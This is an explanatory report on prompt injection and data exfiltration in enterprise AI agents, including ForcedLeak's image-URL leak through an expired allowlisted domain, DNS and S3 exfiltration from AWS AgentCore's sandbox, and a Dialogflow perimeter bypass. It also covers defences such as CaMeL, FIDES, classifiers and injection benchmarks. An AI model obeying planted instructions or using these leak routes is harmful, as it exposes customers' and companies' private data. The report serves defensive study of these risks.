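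An agent's reply can include an image, which the employee's browser requests from a web address the agent supplies. The server at that address receives the whole address, including any text at the end of it. Noma's planted instructions made the agent look up the email addresses of the company's sales leads and add them to an image address. When the browser tried to display the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server. Willison called the attack a "classic" case of the lethal trifecta in a post also titled *ForcedLeak*.

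Salesforce's pages already had a content security policy to guard against this. The policy limits the domains from which the browser can load images, scripts and other material. Noma writes that it could not have got any data out without bypassing this policy.

One of the domains on the allowlist had belonged to Salesforce, but the company let the registration expire, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser checks whether the domain in an image's address is on the list, not who owns it, so it sent the image request to Noma.

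The list also allowed images from any address under the domains of some public hosting services, where outsiders can rent space. An attacker might have been able to use one of those addresses without buying anything, though Noma did not test this.

The injection part of Noma's test is weaker evidence than the network part. Noma wrote the employee's request and settled on wording that told the agent to answer the lead's questions. Many employees would ask only for a summary, and Noma doesn't report results for other requests or how often the attack worked. It gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and warns that sales plans and internal messages were also at risk, but it demonstrated only the theft of email addresses. The expired domain, however, would have let through any data that an agent put in an image address, no matter how the attacker had misled the agent.

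### Salesforce's list of trusted addresses

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back the expired domain, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. On 8 September, it also began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs for its agents, as Martin (2025) reports in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. Any external URL an agent produces must now be on a list the customer's administrator maintains.

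PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how this works in the Agentforce chat window. Before the reply appears, Salesforce replaces every address that is not on the list with a short placeholder. The browser never receives the original address, so it cannot request it. Salesforce does this for ordinary links and addresses inside page code as well as images, which also makes it harder for an attacker to show the employee a fake sign-in page.

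This is a stronger defence than the browser's policy alone, but it still works by comparing domain names. If a supplier lets a domain on a customer's list expire, whoever buys it has the same opportunity Noma had. Salesforce can look after its own domains, but each customer is now responsible for removing old entries from its own list.

Administrators also have a reason to make their lists of trusted URLs too broad. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warns that enforcement can break agents that link to outside documentation or feedback forms. An administrator can fix this quickly with a wildcard that covers every address under a domain. Each entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce organisation, not just to agents.

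PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where users can publish their own content. It also recommends blocking images from a trusted domain unless the agent needs to display them. An agent that only links to a help page, for example, does not need permission to load images from it.

Salesforce uses the same approach in Agentforce Coworker, a newer assistant that is in beta. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the assistant removes web addresses unless an administrator has approved them. Salesforce's example of an address to approve is Google Docs, where anyone can publish a document. A company that keeps its files there may need to approve it, but this offers less protection than approving a domain that only the company controls.

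### Domain-name lookups from Amazon's sandbox

When customers set up an AgentCore code interpreter, they choose one of three network modes, which AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* lists as Public, Sandbox and VPC. Public mode gives the code full internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network in the customer's account whose rules the customer sets. Sandbox mode needs almost no set-up, and AWS originally advertised it as "complete isolation with no external access".

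Two security companies independently found that code in Sandbox mode could still look up domain names. BeyondTrust (2026) published its findings on 16 March and Unit 42 on 7 April.

Before a program connects to a named server, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to find the server's numerical address. If the nearest DNS server does not have the answer, it passes the query on until it reaches a server that the domain's owner runs. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive lookups from a computer that cannot connect to the attacker directly. Hostile code can put data into the name it looks up, and the attacker can put commands into the answer. A rule that only blocks connections does not stop this, because the code never connects to the attacker's server.

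AWS left lookups on because the interpreter had to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, and programs find S3 by name. BeyondTrust describes access to S3 from Sandbox mode as a key customer requirement.

Unit 42 discovered the route after finding that the interpreter's virtual machine held an address for uploading logs to S3, which suggested that DNS lookups had to work. Its researchers looked up an Amazon domain and then an unrelated one, and got answers for both. They then sent a test word in a lookup, and it reached their own server immediately. Sandbox mode answered lookups for any domain, although AWS could have supported S3 by answering only those for its own services.

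To exploit this, an attacker first needs to get hostile code into the interpreter. BeyondTrust did so by planting instructions in a data file of the kind a user might ask a chatbot to analyse. The model read the file and included the instructions in the code it wrote. BeyondTrust adds that hostile code could also arrive in one of the more than 270 third-party software packages that come with the interpreter.

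Once running, the code used only lookups to collect commands from the researchers' server and return the results. This gave the researchers almost interactive control of the interpreter. They listed the storage buckets that its execution role could open, and they read three files of invented customer details, passwords for programs and revenue figures.

The largest of those files held 228 bytes, about as much as a long text message. Each lookup carries very little data, so the test doesn't show how long an attacker would need to copy a large database. Unit 42 points out that an attacker could also use lookups to send out the interpreter's temporary credentials. With those credentials, the attacker could presumably download the files directly from another computer at normal speed, instead of through lookups.

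The possible damage depended on the interpreter's execution role. Unit 42 warns that customers often gave interpreters in Sandbox mode more powerful roles than they would have given interpreters with internet access, because they trusted the promised isolation. BeyondTrust writes that one default role from Amazon's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and stored secret in an account, which is broader access than Unit 42 listed in its own study of the toolkit.

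### Amazon's repair

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November "due to other factors". In December, it decided to change its documentation instead. AWS then said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation.

Many accounts of the flaw end here, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, from March 2026. AWS closed the route after all on 15 April, according to the updated timeline in BeyondTrust's report, which now states that data can no longer leave through lookups. The report is confusing on this point because its advice and answers to common questions still date from before the repair.

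AWS has changed its documentation along with the product. For a time, its guide said that Sandbox mode could "perform DNS resolution". The current version, *Resource management*, describes "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentions only S3. This is consistent with the fix, but the guide does not say that lookups of other domain names fail.

The cloud consultant Mariusz Gebala provides better evidence in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Gebala ran the same code in each mode on 26 April, eleven days after the repair.

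| Mode | Could the code look up outside names? | Where could it connect? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anywhere on the internet |
| Sandbox | No | S3 only |
| VPC without DNS filtering | Yes | Only services that the private network provides access to |
| VPC with DNS filtering | No | Only services that the private network provides access to |

Gebala believes that AWS tightened Sandbox mode before 7 April, which conflicts with BeyondTrust's date. BeyondTrust's date is more reliable, because the company dealt directly with AWS and Gebala ran his test after both dates. He also suggests that Unit 42 may really have tested what is now Public mode. That is unlikely, because Unit 42 describes all three modes separately and BeyondTrust found the same behaviour in Sandbox mode.

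His results come from one day and one Amazon region, Frankfurt. A customer can repeat the basic check in a few minutes by having the interpreter look up a harmless external domain name.

### Lookups from a private network

Gebala also tested VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation, using a private network with no connection to the internet. His code could not connect to an outside server, but it could still look up the server's name. By default, programs in such a network send their lookups to a DNS server that Amazon runs, and this server passes them on to the wider internet even when the network itself has no internet connection.

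Sandbox mode has blocked lookups of outside names since April, but in VPC mode the customer has to block them. A customer who moved from Sandbox to VPC mode because of the March reports, and did nothing about lookups, may therefore have weaker protection than one who stayed in Sandbox mode.

The remedy is Amazon's Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, which filters lookups by domain name. Gebala allowed names under Amazon's domain and blocked all others. When he reran the test, lookups of outside names failed and the Amazon services he needed still worked. The basic filter costs $0.60 per million lookups.

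AWS also recommended this filter to Unit 42. *Network architecture*, a sample design from AWS, gives the filter two modes. Enforcement mode blocks names that are not on the list, while observation mode only records them. Observation mode helps customers find out which names an agent needs, but data can still leave until they switch to enforcement.

Gebala showed that the route was open in VPC mode, but he did not set up a server to receive stolen data, so he did not carry out a theft. A theft would probably have worked, because the earlier demonstrations relied on the same kind of lookup.

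### Storage as a way out

Sandbox mode was still not completely isolated after the lookup route was closed, because it has to reach S3. S3 stores files for all Amazon's customers, including any attacker who opens an account. By itself, a rule that allows connections to S3 allows connections to an attacker's buckets as well as the company's.

In *Global S3*, Sonrai Security worked with BeyondTrust's researcher to extend the earlier attack so that commands and results travelled through a storage bucket instead of domain name lookups. A file can be far larger than a domain name, so this route would suit an attacker who wanted to take a lot of data. Gebala found that Sandbox mode could still connect to S3 after the April repair, although he did not try to steal anything that way.

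Gebala advises limiting which buckets the interpreter's role can use. This reduces what an attacker can read, but it may not stop data from getting out. In Sonrai's demonstration, the owner of the receiving bucket authorised the uploads in advance, so the interpreter's role did not need permission to write to it. In VPC mode, the private network reaches S3 through an endpoint, and the customer can also give that endpoint a policy naming the permitted buckets.

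Administrators may also overlook some interpreters when they check these settings. AWS supplies a ready-made interpreter in every region where AgentCore is available, and Gebala found that it does not appear when a program lists the account's interpreters. AWS says this interpreter has the most restrictive default settings, so it is probably not the most exposed, but an automated inventory would miss any agent that depends on it.

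### Google's perimeter and the Dialogflow runtime

Google's VPC Service Controls have a similar name to Amazon's VPC mode but work differently. A customer draws a perimeter around one or more of its projects, and Google refuses requests that would move data across it through Google's own services. This guards against people with valid credentials, whom ordinary permission checks would let through. For example, an employee inside the perimeter might have permission to read a file but be unable to copy it to a storage bucket in a private project outside the perimeter.

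Varonis found that Dialogflow's Code Blocks could send data past this perimeter. An attacker could use this flaw without replacing any of Google's files, and Varonis reported it as separate from the code replacement in Rogue Agent.

Suppose the insurer with the claims bot had put its project inside a perimeter. Dialogflow would still have had to pass each conversation to the Code Blocks runtime, which Google ran outside both the project and the perimeter. If a block had contacted a server on the internet, the connection would have run from Google's runtime to that server without crossing the perimeter, so the perimeter's rules would not have applied.

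Cloud Run lets programs connect to the internet by default, and the runtime did not enforce Google's stated ban on remote calls. In Varonis' test, a code block in an agent protected by a perimeter used a preinstalled standard library to exchange data with an outside server. The server could therefore send commands as well as receive conversations.

To use the bypass, an attacker needed permission to edit a playbook, and could often read the bot's conversations already. The bypass still mattered because companies use a perimeter to stop people with such access from taking data elsewhere. An attacker who also used Rogue Agent's altered runner could send out other agents' conversations by the same route.

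The insurer could not have fixed this itself. An AgentCore customer can switch from Sandbox mode to VPC mode and filter the lookups, but Dialogflow customers had no access to the runtime's network settings. Their only options were to avoid Code Blocks or restrict who could edit playbooks. An administrator who inspected the perimeter would have found it correctly configured.

Google received Varonis' report in November 2025, released a first update in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis says Google has repaired all the affected components but does not explain how. Google might have blocked outbound connections from the runtime or brought them under the customer's perimeter. The difference matters to a company whose rules allow some destinations and forbid others. Varonis has not published a retest of the bypass since the repair. A customer can check whether the bypass still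 works by having a Code Block in a test agent try to contact a server the customer owns.

### Approved tools and the wrong recipient

A network rule can allow or refuse a connection based on the server at the other end. When an agent sends an email, it connects to the company's own mail service, which the rules have to allow, and that connection is the same whether the message is going to a colleague or an attacker.

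ShareLeak and PipeLeak got customer data out this way. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* notes that PipeLeak bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce introduced after ForcedLeak. A better-maintained list of trusted addresses would not have helped, because the data was in an email, not in a web address that Salesforce could remove. In AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow, the data did not leave the platform.

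Stopping such a transfer requires a check on the action itself. PromptArmor gives human approval as an example, and Salesforce began extending human approval to more actions shortly before it enforced Trusted URLs. Two August 2025 notices in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list ten standard actions that now need confirmation, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. None of the ten sends email, although according to the later notice, Salesforce is applying the measure to all standard actions.

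Customers also build custom actions. Salesforce only recommends that they require approval for sensitive ones, and Adversa AI confirms that this is optional. If a company requires approval for email, the employee still has to notice that the recipient is a stranger or that the message contains other customers' records.

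## Why do working permission checks let injected actions through?

In most of the thefts that used injected text, every permission check worked. The agent had permission to read the hostile message, look up the records and send the email. No company would have approved the whole sequence, but nothing in the system checked the actions together.

### What a permission check compares

An ordinary permission check takes an identity, an action and a resource, and looks for a rule that allows the combination. Suppose a company's support agent answers email under its own account. A stranger sends it a message with hidden instructions to look up every customer and send the list to an outside address. If the model follows them, the company's systems carry out three checks:

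| Step | Identity | Action | Resource | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the stranger's message | Support agent | Read | Shared inbox | Allowed |
| Look up the customers | Support agent | Query | Customer table | Allowed |
| Send the list | Support agent | Send | Company mail service | Allowed |

All three results are correct, because the agent needs these permissions to help genuine customers. The mail service has no information about whose text led to the request or where the contents of the email came from. An administrator could add a condition, such as a list of permitted recipients, but the service would still treat a request that a stranger caused like any other request that meets the condition.

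Information can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent then makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which program is calling, but it cannot check whether the user authorised the payment.

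### Hardy's compiler

Programs misused their authority in this way long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. They could name a file for it to save debugging output in. The compiler also kept its own statistics file, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which included the company's billing records. One user named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

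The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare. When it tried to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Checking file names would not have worked well either, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a file name. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The compiler would use a separate capability of its own for the statistics, so each request would come with its own authority.

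### From a compiler to a language model

Part of this remedy also works for agents. For example, a capability for the customer's own booking would have kept Tenable's travel agent from opening anyone else's.

However, Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, so its programmers knew which line wrote the debugging output and could have attached the user's capability there. An agent has no such line, because its model generates actions from a mixture of the company's instructions and other people's text. A support agent with capabilities for the inbox, the customer table and the mail service could still be misled into using all three for a stranger. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike a classical confused deputy, which developers can fix.

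*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much capabilities still help. The system gives an agent a capability that limits the purpose of its work, the kinds of data it may move, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send to. The agent can pass some of this authority to a helper but can never add to it. Cancelling the task cancels the helpers' capabilities too.

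The team gave hostile text to two small open models, which attempted the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. The system blocked every attempt. In a longer test, where agents exchanged messages and could revise a blocked plan, it reduced the runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. All nine leaks came from a code-review task that required the agent to post a comment outsiders could see. The agent needed permission to post there, and the system did not examine what the agent posted.

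Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any check that ignores the content and volume of what an agent sends. If the check allows a harmless comment on a public page, it must also allow one that contains a secret, because it cannot distinguish the two requests. The protection also depends on how carefully somebody sets the first capability. When the team added one unnecessary outside destination, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

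*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that opens something its user has no permission to open. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salary and get it because the agent has access to the personnel database. Running the agent with the user's credentials prevents this, but would not have prevented AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow, because the administrator was allowed to read the ticket that the agent copied. Hardy's broader account fits that attack better, since the agent used the administrator's authority to carry out someone else's request.

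### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives makers a simpler test, which is whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three is enough to prevent data theft. Willison aims this advice particularly at people who connect tools from different suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination. A single tool can also provide all three. He cites one for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read reports filed by strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

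The test is easy to apply, but outward communication is harder to rule out than it sounds. Willison counts images and clickable links, as well as email, as ways to send data out, and researchers got data out of Amazon's sandbox through domain-name lookups. In the ServiceNow attack, the data left through the attacker's own ticket.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. Tenable's $0 trip required hostile text and permission to edit the booking, but not private data or a way to send data out. An agent that passes Willison's test could still delete records or approve a payment.

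A typical support agent counts as dangerous under the trifecta, but the trifecta does not distinguish a reply containing the customer's own order from one containing every customer's orders. Telling them apart requires tracking where the data came from.

### When an editing permission also lets someone run code

In both Rogue Agent and XM Cyber's attack on Google's agent service, anyone with permission to edit an agent could also run code that could reach data outside that agent. Tracking the origin of text would therefore not have stopped either one.

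Better handling of prompts would not have stopped either attack, because neither one misled a model. A provider can close this gap by requiring a separate permission to add code and by isolating that code from other agents and from the platform's files.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats protection against tampering as a separate principle from least privilege and the control of information. Under this principle, an attacker must not be able to alter the parts of a system that enforce its rules. Defences against injected text also depend on this, because an attacker who can overwrite the program that tracks where data came from can make it approve anything.

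### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data, copies the labels to anything made from that data, and checks them before an action takes place. Security researchers have used it since the 1970s. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally relate it to Hardy's confused deputy problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to agents with two kinds of label. A trust label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data. A secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only people who may read both may read the result:

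readers(result) = readers(first piece) ∩ readers(second piece)

Suppose a customer named Mia emails a shop about her order, and Omar is another customer.

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's email | Untrusted | Mia and support staff |
| Mia's order record | Trusted | Mia and support staff |
| Omar's order record | Trusted | Omar and support staff |
| Reply made from Mia's email and her record | Untrusted | Mia and support staff |
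| Reply made from Mia's email and both records | Untrusted | Support staff only |

Under the secrecy rule, the agent may send an email only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The reply about Mia's own order can go to Mia, but the reply that also draws on Omar's record cannot. Neither can go to an unknown address. The wording of any hidden instructions makes no difference, because the check uses the labels, not the text.

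Under the trust rule, an agent may take an action with consequences, such as issuing a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. An ordinary agent could therefore no longer issue refunds once it had read Mia's email, even if she was owed one. If the rule also applied to every outgoing email, the agent could not answer her. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a tool that sends data to satisfy either rule.

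The method depends on correct labels. If somebody marks the whole customer table as readable by every customer, the secrecy check will let Mia receive Omar's record. The shop also needs a reliable way to establish that an address belongs to Mia. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only data passing directly from one place to another, so an outsider might still learn something by observing which actions the agent takes.

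### CaMeL and FIDES

Two research systems from 2025 try to preserve an agent's usefulness by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out the tool calls before any outside data arrives.
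2. A second model, which has no tools, does the work that involves untrusted text, such as summarising an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before each tool call.

Hidden instructions in an email can still spoil the summary and affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but they cannot add a new step. The rules in the third part are still necessary because an attacker might otherwise alter the data that a legitimate step sends.

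On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent while under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and also reports that no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

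FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model continue planning during the task. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a placeholder. The planning model can pass the placeholder to another tool or have an isolated model process the stored data. It can also open the data itself, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the trust rule may block its next action.

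Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES with its label checks turned off, and none with the checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the team examined them and concluded that none was a real breach. Hiding the text from the planning model prevented most of the attacks, and the label checks stopped the rest.

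The loss of usefulness was large. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures were intentional, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the placeholders or opened data it did not need. FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1, which has stronger reasoning, so current models would probably lose less than the table suggests.

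The security result also depended on favourable labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would not have a list of attacks to work from and could easily overlook a field, as many companies did with web forms that fed their sales records.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, built a successor, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and rules so it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals overall.

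The team also argues that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to these systems. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, while the benchmark lets the undefended agent act freely. An agent with labels has to ask only when it cannot establish that an action follows the rules. This argument applies well to an assistant working beside an employee, but it hardly applies to an agent that runs unattended.

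Narisetty and colleagues warn that most tests of these defences use attacks written before the defence existed. Other defences looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted to them. The team tried an attack adapted to Progent, which applies rules to each tool call. Progent had reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only one small model and one handwritten type of attack.

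### When protected agents pass text to each other

A group of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, demonstrated this with one agent that read a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

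The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the planted text as data, so it did not change their plans. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as if its user had written it, so its planning model read the planted text as an instruction and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

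The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into instructions and data. The instructions may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the data. The evaluation compared the systems on a version of AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, using five models and 949 attack cases for each.

| Protection | Average attack success | Success with GPT-4.1 | Success with GPT-5.5 |
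|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without defences, so we can learn little from this benchmark about how much the defences help the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because participants in a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model tested.

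In the team's separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter can still miss some indirect influences, a known weakness that may leave a trusted label on a value that depends on untrusted data.

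### Acting on strangers' messages

A plan written before the agent reads any email works for a request such as "summarise my inbox", but it may not work for a support agent, whose job is to do what customers ask in their emails.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *AgentDyn* with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent had to change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53 per cent of the tasks, and 38 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT, which lets a second component approve changes to the plan, was the best compromise among the systems that restrict an agent's actions. With GPT-4o, it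 completed 30 per cent of the tasks and let through fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks.

The test was particularly hard on CaMeL because Li and colleagues chose tasks that nobody could plan in advance and told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. They did not test FIDES. Their results are reason for concern about agents that work unsupervised, such as Zenity's customer-service agent, but are weaker evidence about assistants that can consult someone.

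One way to meet the objection is to let a stranger's message choose only from a short list of actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for meeting requests in email. An isolated model reads the email and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model creates a calendar entry without seeing the details that go into it. A stranger could add a false meeting to the calendar but could not make the agent send out records. The researchers left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so the benchmark results do not measure how well they work.

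PRUDENTIA can instead ask the user to vouch for a message. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once rather than approving ten actions. But the user has to notice any hidden instruction first, because the agent will treat the whole email as trusted from then on.

For customer service, the most useful rule may be that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. David C takes this rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While handling Mia's email, the shop's agent could do only what Mia could do on the shop's website. It could look up her order and request a refund under the usual conditions, but it could not open Omar's order, whatever her email said.

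Web browsers already work somewhat like this. They run code from websites the user has never visited, but restrict what that code can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this comparison and explains that such restrictions are harder to apply to agents. A browser can usually identify the address that code came from, but an agent often can't identify the source of an instruction once text from different sources is mixed together. A shop can avoid some of this difficulty by handling each customer's message in a separate session, with tools that reach only that customer's records.

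The rule is less helpful when an agent handles many people's messages at once. A sales agent comparing fifty leads would have only the privileges that all fifty senders share, which would probably not include opening any of their records. Here the company would have to keep the leads' text away from the planning model, or have an employee approve what the agent does with it.

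## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how well do they hold?

A company that uses an agent builder usually cannot redesign its agents around a research system such as CaMeL or FIDES, so it must choose from the safeguards the platform offers. Classifiers and specially trained models are meant to stop hostile text from misleading an agent, but new wording can defeat them. Limits on which tools an agent can use and whom it can send data to still work after the text has misled it, but they restrict what the agent can do for customers. Human approval and automatic checks of tool calls can stop a harmful action just before it happens, if the person or program recognises that it is harmful.

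### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a program that estimates whether text contains hostile instructions. Copilot Studio has one built in and applies it to users' messages and outside content. Customers do not have to set anything up, and Microsoft describes custom agents as "secure by default".

Researchers have still got past such protection several times. Zenity Labs judged Microsoft's 2025 fix to be mainly a classifier and compared it to adding one more sample to a list of known malware. ShareLeak worked later that year even though Copilot Studio flagged the request. AppOmni's ticket attack worked with ServiceNow's injection protection turned on.

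These cases show that classifiers can fail, but not how often, since researchers publish the attacks that work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives a better measure. Anthropic runs detectors, called probes, on tool results before the model acts on them. The security company Gray Swan tested the model on 40 coding tasks with an automated attacker called Shade, which made 200 attempts at each task. The probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent. For another model, Claude Opus 5, they reduced it from 2.68 to 0.39 per cent.

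The probes therefore stopped roughly four out of five attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or slightly more. However, Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not adapt it to the new ones, so an attacker who studied the current model and its probes might succeed more often.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. A supplier's claim that its classifier blocks nearly all known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will block new ones.

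False alarms are the classifier's main drawback. A customer who writes "ignore my last message and cancel the order instead" is making a normal request, but it resembles an injection. If an agent receives 10,000 genuine messages a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of them, 50 customers a day get no help. Making the classifier less strict reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

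### Models trained to resist injection

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside content. Models differ widely in how well they do this, so customers who can choose the model on their platform can reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant one.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

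Unlike a stranger, the participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Zenity, by contrast, needed two emails to learn the names of its agent's tools and data sources. But each attack in the competition had to work in a single turn, whereas a real attacker could change tactics after seeing a reply. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen.

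Gray Swan has since turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted one set of results in July, and Anthropic published another in September. The table shows how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once.

| Model | Results published | After 1 attempt | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
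| Muse Spark | July 2026 | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Not given | 9.2% |

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases, although he considers it impossible to prevent in general. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts more than doubled. Because scores depend on the attacks tested, customers can compare models fairly only on the same version of the benchmark.

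The September results for agents that call tools are the most relevant to a support agent, because the other scenarios involve writing code or operating a computer's screen. None of the attacks on Fable 5.1 in the tool scenarios succeeded, even after 15 attempts. This is encouraging, but competition participants had written the attacks for other models. Anthropic leaves out the models they targeted, because attacks tailored to a model usually work better against it. The result therefore shows that attackers cannot simply reuse these known attacks on Fable 5.1, but it gives less information about attacks designed for it.

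Fable 5.1 had the best benchmark score, but Shade misled it more easily than two of Anthropic's other models. With the probes on, Shade succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 coding tasks against Fable 5.1, compared with 11 against Opus 5 and 5 against Claude Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to injection, so customers cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

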